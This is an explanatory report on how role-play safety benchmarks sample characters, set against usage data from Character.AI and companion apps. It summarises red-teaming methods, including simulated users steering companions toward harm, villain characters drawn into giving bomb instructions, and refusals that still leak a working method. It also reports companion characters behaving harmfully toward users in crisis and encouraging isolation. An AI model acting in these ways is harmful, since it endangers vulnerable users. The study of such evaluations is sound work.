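# How the choice of characters from popular media biases role-play safety benchmarks

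## What a role-play safety benchmark measures and why its characters matter

A role-play safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI language model stays safe while playing a character. The character may be a television detective, a historical figure, or a flatmate made up for the test. A tester assigns the model the character, presents it with harmful requests or risky situations, and counts how often its answers could cause harm.

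A media character comes from a published work such as a film, series, game or book. An original character is one that a user, a researcher or another model invented. Developers of role-playing systems rely heavily on published material. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists novels, film and television scripts, anime and biographies as the common sources. People who chat with AI characters for fun or company also talk to original ones, so results from a test full of film villains may or may not apply to their conversations.

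Two kinds of service offer these conversations to the public. On a character platform, such as Character.AI, users create characters and chat with ones made by others. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, note that one platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, both original and from media. A companion app, such as Replika, centres on one lasting AI partner or friend, and Wei and colleagues excluded Replika from their study for that reason. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) calls Character.AI a companion app, and *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Replika. The difference matters for sampling because a character platform has a public list of characters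 to draw from, while a companion app mostly has private ones, about one per user. This report uses "companion platforms" for both kinds.

Many people use these services. In November 2026, a group of US state attorneys general said Character.AI had data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The number of regular users is probably smaller, since not all accounts are active. The company filed for bankruptcy in October (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026), but the platform is still running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says a buyer will keep it going, without the under-18 accounts, if a court approves the sale after hearings on 7 and 8 December.

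### How a model comes to play a character

The easy way to make a model play a character is to describe the character in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This description, called the character's profile, can be a single line. Wang and colleagues give the example "You are now a British nobleman", followed by a request for elegant answers. They add that a line like this changes the style well enough, but that the model tends to fall out of character as the conversation goes on.

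Researchers usually write more. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told each model that it was an expert actor, named the character, and supplied a profile and a scene. For Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king of *Game of Thrones*, the profile lists traits such as cruel, impulsive and vain, and the scene is a royal procession through a starving, hostile crowd. The profiles that Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* average nearly 600 words.

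The other way is further training on the character's dialogue, which changes the model itself. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), for instance, trained models on ten roles from RoleBench, a dataset of characters from scripts. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rates both methods as highly effective. Training needs prepared data and more work for each new character, whereas a prompt needs no training but leaves less room for the conversation.

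According to Wei and colleagues, many platforms fine-tune a model to hold a persona steadily and talk with fewer restrictions, and users then supply the individual characters. Such training can weaken a model's safeguards even in areas unrelated to role-play. A benchmark that gives character profiles to an unmodified model therefore can't establish how safe a platform is, however well the characters are chosen.

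### The parts of a benchmark

A role-play safety benchmark has characters, questions or scenarios, a model under test, a judge and a score. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which all five are easy to see.

Its characters are invented rather than taken from films or books. The researchers assembled 1,300 imaginary users, 100 for each of 13 categories of harm, and had GPT-4o write a companion to suit each one. Each companion has a name, a description that includes its relationship with the user, and a personality.

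Each scenario is two sentences long. One sentence gives a recent event and the user's reason for turning to the companion. The other gives a conversational move, such as a request or a sign of dependence, that could draw out a particular harmful behaviour.

Ten models then played the companions. Each received the profile and the conversation but no information about which harm was being tested. Another model played the user, with instructions to push the conversation towards the harmful behaviour.

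Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged every conversation safe or unsafe. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The score is the percentage of conversations labeled unsafe. Averaged over four conversation lengths, it ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. The average across the ten models rose from 9.8% when the companion spoke once to 28.1% when it spoke seven times.

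Wei and colleagues put single questions to characters on live platforms, drawn from a set of 5,000. A judge model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as unsafe. The resulting percentage isn't comparable with the one in *CompanionSafe*, where a character has seven chances to fail in each seven-turn conversation and one failure makes the whole conversation count as unsafe.

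### One request, three characters

Suppose a user asks a character how to build a bomb. The model and the wording stay the same, and only the profile changes.

Refusing a harmful request is easy for a model playing a hero, such as an upright fire officer, because its safety training favours refusal and the character would refuse too.

When a model plays a villain, staying in character can conflict with answering safely. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, illustrate the problem with the Joker, who gives detailed bomb-making instructions as part of the plot of a role-playing game. They argue that unsafe answers become likely when the request fits the villain's background, which they call risk coupling. A model playing a poisoner from a costume drama might therefore be less likely to explain how to make explosives. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out a related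 difficulty in *The Oscars of AI Theater*. The more helpful a model is to the user, the worse it plays a character who is the user's enemy.

The profile of an ordinary invented friend contains nothing related to bombs. The model's answer to a question about them will therefore mostly reflect how it handles such requests outside role-play, although a user who appeals to the friendship might change it.

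A friendly character can be riskier to play than a villain. Suppose a user tells a character who is her devoted friend that she has stopped seeing her family because this friendship is all she needs. A warm, possessive reply would suit the character but harm the user. *CompanionSafe* includes manipulation and control among its categories for this sort of case.

There is some evidence that how menacing a character seems is a poor guide to how harmfully it behaves. Liao, Lim and colleagues ran long conversations between simulated users in suicidal crisis and three Character.AI characters, all on the platform's default model. At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 85.0% of conversations with a best friend, 86.7% with a bully and 92.5% with a therapist. With 120 conversations per character, the bully and the best friend differ by only two conversations. One character of each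 type is far too few to rank the types, and rates this high left little room for the bully's to be higher. Still, someone who tested only the bully, expecting it to be the worst case, would have missed the therapist's higher rate.

### Unsafe answers, refusals and faithful acting

Papers on role-play report three outcomes that readers easily confuse. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of answers that a judge marks as unsafe. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Portrayal fidelity is how closely the answers match the character. The table shows how these outcomes differ when a model playing a villain receives the bomb request.

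| The villain's reply | Unsafe answer? | Refusal? | Portrayal fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions, in the villain's voice | Yes | No | High |
| The model drops the part and declines | No | Yes | Low |
| Threats and gloating, with no usable detail | No | Depends on the judge | High |
| A polite refusal, then another method that works | Yes | On the surface | Low |

The refusal rate does not determine the unsafe-answer rate. A model can answer safely without refusing, for example by explaining the dangers and giving only general information. For this reason, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used separate classifiers for refusal and harmfulness. A refusal can also be unsafe. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, has a category for replies that nominally refuse but then supply partial instructions or an equivalent method.

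Fidelity needs a different kind of judge. Yi and colleagues had a model list every point at which an answer departed from the character's traits and grade each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). Their score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the grades, Dₘ is the highest single grade, and T is the number of turns the character speaks, a small bonus because longer dialogues leave more room for error. A villain who speaks four times and has one lapse of grade 4, perhaps a sudden fit of kindness, gets 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

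That formula does not include harm to the user. The models averaged 3.21 for the most virtuous characters and 2.62 for villains, and Yi and colleagues link the drop to safety training, which discourages the deceit and manipulation that playing a villain requires. A low fidelity score for a villain is therefore not a safety failure, and may be a side effect of the safeguards working. Jun and colleagues report results that fit this reading. All five of their models scored lower on portrayal for immoral characters, but a separate check for harmfulness flagged fewer than 0.7% of utterances.

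Some published scores mix role-play quality with safety. PersonaGym, one of the tests Jun and colleagues used, averages five ratings into a single "persona score", and one of the five is control of toxic language. AI judges are also biased. Wang and colleagues cite research in which such judges gave high marks to fluent answers that broke character.

### Who is in the sample

Two terms from survey research help describe the problem of choosing characters. A town council that wants to know how residents travel to work might phone 500 people from the landline directory. The target population, the full group the council wants to describe, is every resident with a job. The sampling frame, the list it draws names from, is the directory. People who own only a mobile phone can't be selected, even if the council phones 5,000 people instead of 500.

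Role-play benchmarks have frames too, though the word seldom appears in their papers. For their well-known characters, Jun and colleagues took three or four major figures from each of 34 famous films, dramas and animations on the fan-wiki site Fandom. That list could not include original characters, so they generated 102 separately. Wei and colleagues sampled each platform's 100 most popular characters, plus 100 at random from the default listing visitors see on arrival. This sample is much closer to what users encounter, but it will rarely if ever include characters that are private or missing from the default listing. *CompanionSafe* has no list, so its frame is in effect whatever GPT-4o tends to write when asked for a companion.

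The target population also needs a careful definition, since it could be all the characters on a platform or all the conversations there. A character with a million chats counts once among the characters but a million times among the conversations.

Once the target population is clear, the first question about a benchmark's characters is whether the sample has the right mix. Villains make up 2.6% of the roughly 54,600 character portrayals in Yi and colleagues' full dataset and 200 of the 800 in their test set. That choice was sensible for comparing villains with heroes, but a plain average over the 800 would give villains almost ten times their share in the full dataset. Anyone who knows the true shares can correct this by reweighting the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population.

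The other question is whether media characters behave like original characters of the same type. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Joffrey Baratheon, whereas its only information about an invented boy tyrant is the profile. If that difference changes how often the model gives unsafe answers, reweighting can't correct for it, because a sample made up entirely of media characters contains no information about original ones. Measuring the effect requires testing the same model on the same requests with both kinds of character, using profiles of similar detail. Film characters in the right proportions could still give misleading results if fame alters the answers, and a skewed mix would do no harm if the model answered the same way in every role.

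## Which characters people use on companion platforms

Judging whether a benchmark has the right mix of characters requires knowing the mix on companion platforms. The most detailed evidence comes from Character.AI, where researchers have copied millions of public character pages. The common assumption that people there mostly talk to original characters is true only for some ways of counting.

### How to count fandom characters

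In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) set out to measure how many characters belong to a fandom. A fandom here is a published fictional universe or a real celebrity around which fans create characters and stories.

They collected their data between July 2024 and January 2025. They started with the users whose characters appeared on the home page, moved on to everyone those users followed, and continued in the same way until they had visited more than two-thirds of the accounts they knew of. They saved up to five randomly chosen characters from each user, about 3 million in all. They analysed the 2,135,118 characters whose greeting, the message that opens a chat, was mainly in English and more than 50 letters long.

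Few greetings include the name of the series they draw on, so Lee and Joseph worked from the names of people. Software picked out the names in each greeting and linked those that appeared together more often than expected by chance. Katsuki Bakugo, for instance, would be grouped with other students from the anime *My Hero Academia*. Language models proposed a fandom for each name, and one of the researchers checked the results. The final list covered 525 fandoms.

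The measured share of fandom characters depends on how much evidence a greeting has to contain. The loose test requires only one name from the list, and 53.8% of characters pass. The strict test requires either a name of two or more words or at least two names from the same fandom, and 25.5% pass. Characters that pass only the loose test have a single one-word match, such as "Harry", which may refer to Harry Potter or to an unrelated character.

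The data leaves out private characters. Following links outward from the home page probably overrepresents popular and active creators, while the limit of five characters per user underrepresents people who have made hundreds. A bug also lost nearly all of the 193,570 characters with long greetings. The 50-letter minimum for greetings excludes some very popular characters. Sukuna, a villain from the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had 333 million chats but was excluded because his greeting is only "Bow down before me, you fool".

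### Are most characters original?

The software can also miss a fandom, because a greeting may describe a well-known character without using a name from the list. Lee and Joseph therefore had annotators check a sample, and they identified a fandom for half of the greetings with no detected fandom name and 65% of those with a single one-word match.

These rates allow a better estimate of the total. The calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the study. It assumes that every character passing the strict test really belongs to a fandom, and applies the annotators' rates to the other two groups:

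0.255 + 0.283 × 0.65 + 0.462 × 0.50 ≈ 0.67

Here 0.283 is the share of characters with a single one-word match and 0.462 is the share with no match. By this estimate, about 67% of the characters are fandom-related. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 57% to 77%, which is wide because the annotators checked only 30 greetings per group. The range doesn't account for annotator mistakes or the gaps in the data.

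A second study, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), used different methods and found a somewhat lower figure, with a fandom character in 57% of the Character.AI characters sampled. The sample was 1,000 English-language characters drawn at random from 5.76 million collected between April and August 2025. The collection started with characters listed in the site's own index and added the other public characters by the same creators. A language model identified the fandom characters by reading everything the creator had written, not only the greeting.

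That figure is more likely too low than too high. When Kieserman and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels for 149 characters, the model had correctly labeled 92% of those with a fandom and all of those without one. If all its errors were missed fandoms, the true share would be about 62%.

By this count, most public characters on Character.AI probably come from a fandom, contrary to the assumption that most are original. The share that are strictly media characters is a little smaller because fandoms include real people. In Lee and Joseph's data, imitations of real people account for about a tenth of interactions with fandom characters.

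### Which fandoms are popular

Characters that passed the strict test had 22.3 billion interactions. Animated series, including anime, accounted for 39% of these, video games for 17%, and universes that span several media, such as Harry Potter, for 12.7%. K-pop singers accounted for 6.6%, other celebrities, many of them YouTubers, for 2.4%, and athletes for 1.1%.

Live-action film and television come well behind animation and games. In Lee and Joseph's chart of fandom types, films rank between athletes (1.1%) and celebrities (2.4%), and television series rank between celebrities and K-pop (6.6%). Film and television together therefore make up between 3.5% and 9%, some of which may not be Western. The multimedia universes include some famous film series, but the total would be less than 22% even if all of them were counted as film.

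The most popular individual fandoms show the same pattern. *My Hero Academia* comes first, followed by *Jujutsu Kaisen*, the shooting game *Call of Duty*, the anime *Demon Slayer* and then Harry Potter. Kieserman and colleagues also found that fandom characters often came from games and anime.

The ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's data are:

| Character | Chats (millions) | Where the character comes from |
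|---|---|---|
| Scaramouche | 457 | *Genshin Impact* (game) |
| Sukuna | 333 | *Jujutsu Kaisen* (anime) |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 | *Attack on Titan* (anime) |
| Alice the Bully | 259 | Original |
| Ghost | 235 | *Call of Duty* (game) |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 | *My Hero Academia* (anime) |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 | Original |
| Isekai narrator | 210 | Original |
| Psychologist | 197 | Original |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 | *Blue Lock* (anime) |

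Six of the top ten characters come from anime or games, and the other four are original characters based on generic types. None comes from Western live-action film or television. One of the original characters also borrows from isekai, an anime genre in which someone lands in another world. The next five characters on the list, including "Older cold man", "CEO Boss" and "Mafia Husband", are all original, so the top fifteen has nine original characters and six from media.

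Western television characters still matter for safety, even though their share is small. Lee and Joseph mention a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who, in his last weeks, talked at length with a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

### Counting characters or counting chats

In Lee and Joseph's data, about 1.6% of the characters receive over 80% of the interactions. The median character has 373 interactions, while Scaramouche has 457 million. A random sample of 100 characters would include, on average, one or two from the most-used 1.6%.

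Kieserman and colleagues also examined 1,468 of the most popular characters, chosen by interactions and by upvotes. Of these, 39% included a fandom character, compared with 57% of their random sample. This may be because fans make many versions of the same hero, which divides the chats among them. The 39% may also be somewhat low, because the site's index left out some popular imitations of real people and characters from big franchises. The researchers tried to make up for this by collecting characters from creators' own pages, but they may have missed some.

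A benchmark designer should therefore expect most characters on the site to come from fandoms, but original characters probably make up a larger share of typical conversations than of the characters available, perhaps a majority.

The usage count on each character's page doesn't measure how many people use the character. Lee and Joseph treat it as the number of chats, whereas Kieserman and colleagues describe it as the number of messages exchanged. If it counts messages, one person who writes to a character all day adds as much as hundreds of people who try it once.

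Including private characters could change the results again. New characters on Character.AI are public by default, but creators can hide them from everyone else, and nobody outside the company can count the hidden ones. This is a guess, but they may include more original characters than the public pages do, since an imaginary partner or a version of a real friend would interest few strangers.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official Discord, an online chat community, and found that 59% created their own characters. However, these users are unusually committed, and the characters they create can still come from popular media, such as Bakugo from *My Hero Academia*.

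On companion apps such as Replika, original characters probably do dominate, because users customise their own companions.

### Romance, bullies and therapists

Knowing whether a character comes from a fandom says little about what the conversation will involve. Kieserman and colleagues also read the profiles for the kind of relationship and situation that the creator had set up:

| Set-up | Popular characters | Random characters |
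|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School | 20% | 14% |
| Possessive or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Danger, captivity or a similar "high stakes" situation | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The "intimate" category ranges from husbands to secret crushes. Only 5% of the popular profiles were clearly not intimate, and the remaining 32% were ambiguous. Violence, unequal power and possessiveness are more common among the popular characters than among the random ones, so a sample that ignores popularity would contain too few characters with these traits to represent what people use.

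These figures describe what creators wrote, not what happened in the chats. A character with "violent" in its profile may be mild in conversation, and a user may act out a treasure hunt with a romantic character.

To find common storylines, Lee and Joseph removed the names from greetings and grouped the greetings that were still similar. Among the most-used themes were meeting a stranger, school crushes, mafia romance, arranged marriage and emotional support. Annotators shown a greeting and several possible themes agreed with the software 69% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The ranking of themes is therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

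In these stories, annotators judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 43% of responses and more powerful in 17%. The phrases most typical of the other characters include "rude", "cold" and various kinds of bully. Alice the Bully, who begins by bumping into the user on purpose, was the fourth most-used character in the data.

Therapist characters are popular too. The "Psychologist" had 197 million chats and opens by asking what brings the user there. Other characters offer comfort to people who are autistic or transgender, or who have been hurting themselves. These conversations carry different risks from a villain's monologue, and a benchmark of film characters could easily contain no such conversations.

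Fandom characters take part in the same storylines. Itoshi Rin is a footballer in *Blue Lock*, but in a popular Character.AI version he has been dating the user for a while. Another character casts the K-pop singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant. A benchmark that chose the right fandoms but took its profiles from a fan wiki and left out the relationship with the user could still test the wrong thing.

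*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit and identified five motives for choosing a character, including immersion in a fandom and social fulfilment. A single chat with a character could serve both of these motives.

Researchers sometimes leave out harsher characters on purpose. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* compared Character.AI with Replika using two neutral Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and an arranged girlfriend. The paper lists "Alice the Bully" among the toxic characters that could artificially inflate the rate of harm. Excluding her makes the comparison fairer, but she has 259 million chats and is a large part of what people use, so leaving her out could make Character.AI look safer than it is in practice.

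### How little users write

A Character.AI profile includes a definition, a field for instructions and backstory that holds up to 32,000 characters of text. Only the name and greeting are required, though, and many creators fill in nothing else. In Lee and Joseph's data, 33% of characters had a long description, a field limited to 500 characters of text, and 4% had a visible definition.

The true share is at least 4% and could be much higher, because creators can keep a definition private. The model still receives a private definition, but visitors to the page can't see it.

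Most greetings are also short. About five in six of the 2.1 million that Lee and Joseph analysed had 500 letters or fewer, or very roughly 100 words. A benchmark with profiles of nearly 600 words, like those of Jun and colleagues, tests characters described much more fully than many on the platform, as far as outsiders can see.

All of this text affects the character. Kieserman and colleagues made 40 test characters, each with an age in only one field (the tagline, description, greeting or definition), and asked each how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer. They then put different ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the contradictions increased, characters became more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in the profile.

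With a short profile, the model relies more on its training data, which probably includes plenty about Bakugo and very little about "Mafia Husband". Researchers who want to reproduce this situation would need to keep some profiles short, even though longer ones make the role-play more consistent.

### Other platforms and general chatbots

Both large counts come from Character.AI, one of the 16 platforms that Wei and colleagues tested for safety. Its mix of characters may not match that of JanitorAI, Talkie, PolyBuzz or Chub. One likely difference is sexual content, which Character.AI filters. Kieserman and colleagues found many Reddit users complaining that the filters interrupted their stories, and warn that tighter restrictions could send people to less regulated sites. If so, those sites would have a higher share of sexual and romantic characters, and a benchmark modelled on Character.AI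 would understate that share.

Some people have AI companions without using a companion platform. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems appeared as the partner in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. About 10% of posts described a relationship that grew out of another use, such as work on a project, and 6.5% described deliberately looking for a companion.

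These percentages do not measure how common each kind of companion is overall. Replika users, for example, have their own forum and may not post in this one. The labels also came from a language model, and a second model agreed with them only moderately. Still, the posts show that some companions never appear on any public list of characters.

Many of these companions are original in the sense that the user developed them through conversation and saved instructions. One member suggested having the AI describe its own style in detail, then reusing that description whenever its personality drifted. Some companions are modelled on characters from published fiction. Another member had held a wedding with two such partners and owned merchandise of the characters. A benchmark for this group would need profiles that develop over months, which neither a fan wiki nor a Character.AI greeting can provide.

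### What may have changed since the data was collected

Both crawls ended before Character.AI restricted its younger users. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). Minors could still make videos and stories with characters.

How much the mix of characters changes without minors depends on how much they had been chatting and with which characters. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that minors made up around 10% of roughly 20 million monthly users. Suppose they also accounted for 10% of chats, and school characters accounted for 20%. Without minors, the school characters' share could fall to 11% if minors had chatted only with those characters, or rise to 22% if they had never chatted with them.

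However, minors may have had far more than a tenth of the chats. Half of the Discord users in Blake and colleagues' study were aged 13 to 17, and Kieserman and colleagues suspect that younger users explain why school settings are more common among the popular characters. It's also unclear how many minors left. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about how the company would verify ages.

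The numbers on character pages are running totals, so they include chats that minors had before the ban. A selection of the most-used characters today therefore partly reflects the tastes of teenagers in 2024. Using the difference between the totals on two dates after the ban would avoid this.

iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) reported that Character.AI had 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, well below the earlier 20 million. The users who left may have liked different characters from those who stayed. Rights holders can also reduce the share of media characters by having them removed.

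In July 2026 Character.AI added characters of its own. *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession* (Vivek, 2026) describes three short drama series made with AI, whose casts viewers can talk to after each episode. These count as media characters because they come from published series. But a model trained before July 2026 would have no information about them beyond their profiles, so in that respect they are more like original characters than like Bakugo.

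## How research datasets choose their characters

The most-used characters on Character.AI are original or come from anime and games, while research datasets take theirs mainly from film and television scripts and novels. Researchers built most of these datasets to test how well a model acts, and safety researchers later reused the characters. The characters in a safety test can therefore depend on a rule written to find good acting parts.

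### How RoleBench chose its 100 roles

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, describe how they built RoleBench, a dataset of 168,093 questions and answers for 100 roles. They wanted to train and test models on imitating a character's way of speaking, so they looked for characters with a recognisable one. The selection went as follows:

1. They collected 661 English film scripts from a public online repository, 255 English television scripts from a dataset called SummScreen, and 24 Chinese scripts.
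2. They gave GPT-4 the titles of the English scripts, without the scripts themselves, and asked it to name main characters with a distinct speaking style. GPT-4 graded each style on a four-step scale from "not distinct" to "extremely distinct".
3. They checked the characters in the top two grades by hand, to see whether each one really came from that script and whether GPT-4 had described the speech correctly. They also picked some characters themselves that fitted GPT-4's preferences. This left 107 roles.
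4. GPT-4 graded the roles again, and all of them still scored very highly.
5. They kept the most distinctive roles and dropped any with fewer than 25 turns of dialogue. This left 95 English roles and five Chinese ones.

The researchers used a shorter process for the Chinese roles, picking five characters by hand from five well-known scripts. They also had people ask GPT-4 basic questions about the characters, to make sure its knowledge of them was good before it wrote their descriptions.

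Each step favours certain characters. The first favours those from works whose scripts are easy to find online in English, which in practice are often Hollywood productions. Wang, Peng and colleagues list the restriction to publicly available scripts as a limitation of their work.

Most of the exclusions happen in the second step, which favours famous characters. At most 95 of the 916 English scripts supplied a role. Because GPT-4 saw only a title, it could name only characters it already knew from its training data, and the basic questions would have exposed any it knew poorly. RoleBench therefore has few if any obscure characters to compare with the famous ones, so it can't show on its own whether fame changes a model's answers.

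The same step favours exaggerated speech. GPT-4's instructions were that a reader should be able to recognise the speaker from the words alone, and that a catchphrase or a strange way of speaking would be "even better". This test would exclude a quiet flatmate who talks like everyone else, but Hannibal Lecter passes it easily. RoleBench's version of him begins one answer with "Three, my dear" when asked for the length of a list of three fruits.

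The second round of grading adds little, since it used the same model and almost the same question. The request for main characters and the 25-turn minimum both favour leading roles, but the minimum can't have mattered much, because only seven roles were removed after the list had shrunk to 107.

Wang, Peng and colleagues call their 100 characters "representative and distinctive". The characters are certainly distinctive, but choosing them for their unusual speech is a poor way to get a representative sample. This hardly mattered for the researchers' purpose, though it matters more when someone uses the same characters to estimate how safe role-play is in general.

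### Who is on the RoleBench list

The published list of roles gives names only, without titles, countries or any other details. The counts below are this reference's own and follow these rules:

- Each English role belongs to the film or series with which its name is most closely linked.
- Ten names stay unplaced because they fit several works or both media: Angel, Caesar, D'Artagnan, Fred Flintstone, Jack, Queen Catherine, Queen Elizabeth I, Rachel Lang, Seth and Sonny.
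- The country is where the producers were based, not where the story takes place.
- A clear villain deliberately kills or tries to kill innocent people and is a main threat in the story. Borderline cases include Salieri in *Amadeus* and the vampire Lestat.

| Feature | The 95 English roles |
|---|---|
| Medium | 71 film, 14 television, 10 unplaced |
| Country | 84 American or British, 1 Spanish, 10 unplaced |
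| Gender | 85 male, 9 female, 1 computer (HAL 9000) |
| Moral type | 10 clear villains, 9 borderline, 76 others |

Another person might put a few names in different rows, but the general pattern would stay the same. The five Chinese roles are the poet Li Bai, the general Zhang Fei, the Monkey King Sun Wukong, an emperor, and Imperial Concubine Hua, who is the only woman among them.

None of the 85 placed roles in RoleBench comes from anime or a video game, and only about six, such as Shrek and Twilight Sparkle, are cartoon characters. More than 90% come from Western live-action film and television. On Character.AI, live-action film and television from all countries account for at most 9% of interactions with fandom characters, so RoleBench overrepresents Western live-action characters by a factor of about ten or more relative to that platform.

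Villains make up between 11% and 20% of the English roles, depending on how many borderline cases count as villains. They make up 2.6% of the much larger set of portrayals that Yi and colleagues took from novels. The two figures come from different judges and definitions, so their exact ratio means little. But a search for memorable talkers would plausibly turn up many villains, such as Freddy Krueger and Jigsaw.

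At least 11 of the English roles are real people, including Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Hawking. A model has probably learned about them as much from biographies and news reports as from film scripts.

### Where other datasets find their characters

RoleBench's method is unusual. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads' "Best Books Ever" list. It obtained the text of 771 books and used a language model to extract the conversations, which produced profiles for 17,966 characters. That is about 23 per book, so the dataset includes minor characters, and a character doesn't need a catchphrase to be selected. The book still has to be famous, but the character can be a servant who appears in two scenes.

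Fantasy is the largest genre in CoSER, at 21.7% of the books, followed by historical novels at 17.0%. Romance makes up 6.5%, although books in other genres contain love stories too. By contrast, creators set up an intimate relationship in more than half of the Character.AI profiles Kieserman and colleagues sampled.

Researchers can easily narrow a broad dataset when they reuse it. *OSPD* (2026), which presents a method for training models to stay in character, started with all 17,966 CoSER characters. It removed 2,814 with thin profiles, 3,247 with fewer than five dialogues, and others with too little text. This left 8,932, about half. Most of the removed characters were the minor figures that set CoSER apart from RoleBench.

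Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) relied least on published works when they built *CharacterBench*. They hired workers to talk in pairs. One worker played a character and filled in its profile, and the other played the user. Other workers made up characters and chatted with language models that played them. Only 77 of the 3,956 characters came from CharacterEval, an older dataset that draws on Chinese novels and scripts. But the rest are not all original, because the workers' characters include celebrities.

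Two smaller datasets also appear often in this literature. ChatHaruhi has 32 characters and focuses on anime. According to the survey by Wang, Chen and Xiao, it contains more than 50,000 rounds of dialogue in Chinese and English. PRODIGy consists of film dialogues in which at least one speaker has a profile. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) used 5,660 of its dialogues in which both speakers have profiles.

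The table puts these datasets beside three from earlier in this reference. The numbers for ChatHaruhi and CharacterEval come from a comparison in *CoSER*.

| Dataset | Source and language | Characters | Type | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatHaruhi (2023) | Anime and other scripts, Chinese and English | 32 | Media | People gathered dialogue from works they had chosen |
| RoleBench (2023) | Film and television scripts, 95 English roles and 5 Chinese | 100 | Media | Distinctive speech, as graded by GPT-4 |
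| CharacterEval (2024) | Chinese novels and scripts | 77 | Media | GPT-4 extracted the dialogue and people checked it |
| PRODIGy (2024) | Film scripts, English | At least 5,660 dialogues | Media | At least one speaker has a profile |
| CharacterBench (2024) | Paid workers and CharacterEval, Chinese with English translation | 3,956 | Mixed | Workers' own choice, plus 77 from CharacterEval |
| CoSER (2025) | Books, mostly English | 17,966 | Media | Top 1,000 on a Goodreads list, if the text was obtainable |
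| Moral RolePlay (2025), by Yi and colleagues | CoSER | 800 in the test set | Media | 200 from each of four moral levels |
| *OSPD* (2026) | CoSER | 8,932 | Media | Full profile and at least five dialogues |
| Jun and colleagues (2026) | Famous works listed on Fandom, and a language model | 102 to 136 media, 102 original | Both | Three or four major figures from each of 34 works |
| *CompanionSafe* (2026) | GPT-4o | 1,300 | Original | One companion for each imaginary user |

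Almost every media dataset in the table requires some form of fame, because it draws on works that have an available script, a place on a list or a fan wiki. WikiRole takes the profiles of its about 4,000 characters from Wikipedia, so each character needs an article there. RoleBench is the only dataset in the table with an explicit rule to select characters for distinctive speech.

### Are the datasets too Western?

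The claim that role-play datasets overrepresent Western film and television fits RoleBench very well, and it fits any study that takes its characters from RoleBench. The part about film also fits PRODIGy.

CoSER fits only half of the claim, because its characters are overwhelmingly Western but come from books. By this report's count, about 80 of the top 100 titles first appeared in English, and the rest in other European languages. All seven Harry Potter novels are among the 100. The difference between books and films may matter little for the best-known characters, since a model that plays Joffrey Baratheon has probably learned about him from discussions of the television series as well as from the novels.

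The claim does not hold for CharacterEval and CharacterBench, which are in Chinese, or for ChatHaruhi, which focuses on anime. Recent research uses CharacterBench. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 650 of its samples, then tested them on SocialBench, a set of 500 characters from books, films and online platforms.

A dataset's language does not reliably indicate where its characters come from. Zhou and colleagues wrote CharacterBench in Chinese and used GPT-4o to translate it into English, so the characters in the English version are ones that Chinese workers thought of.

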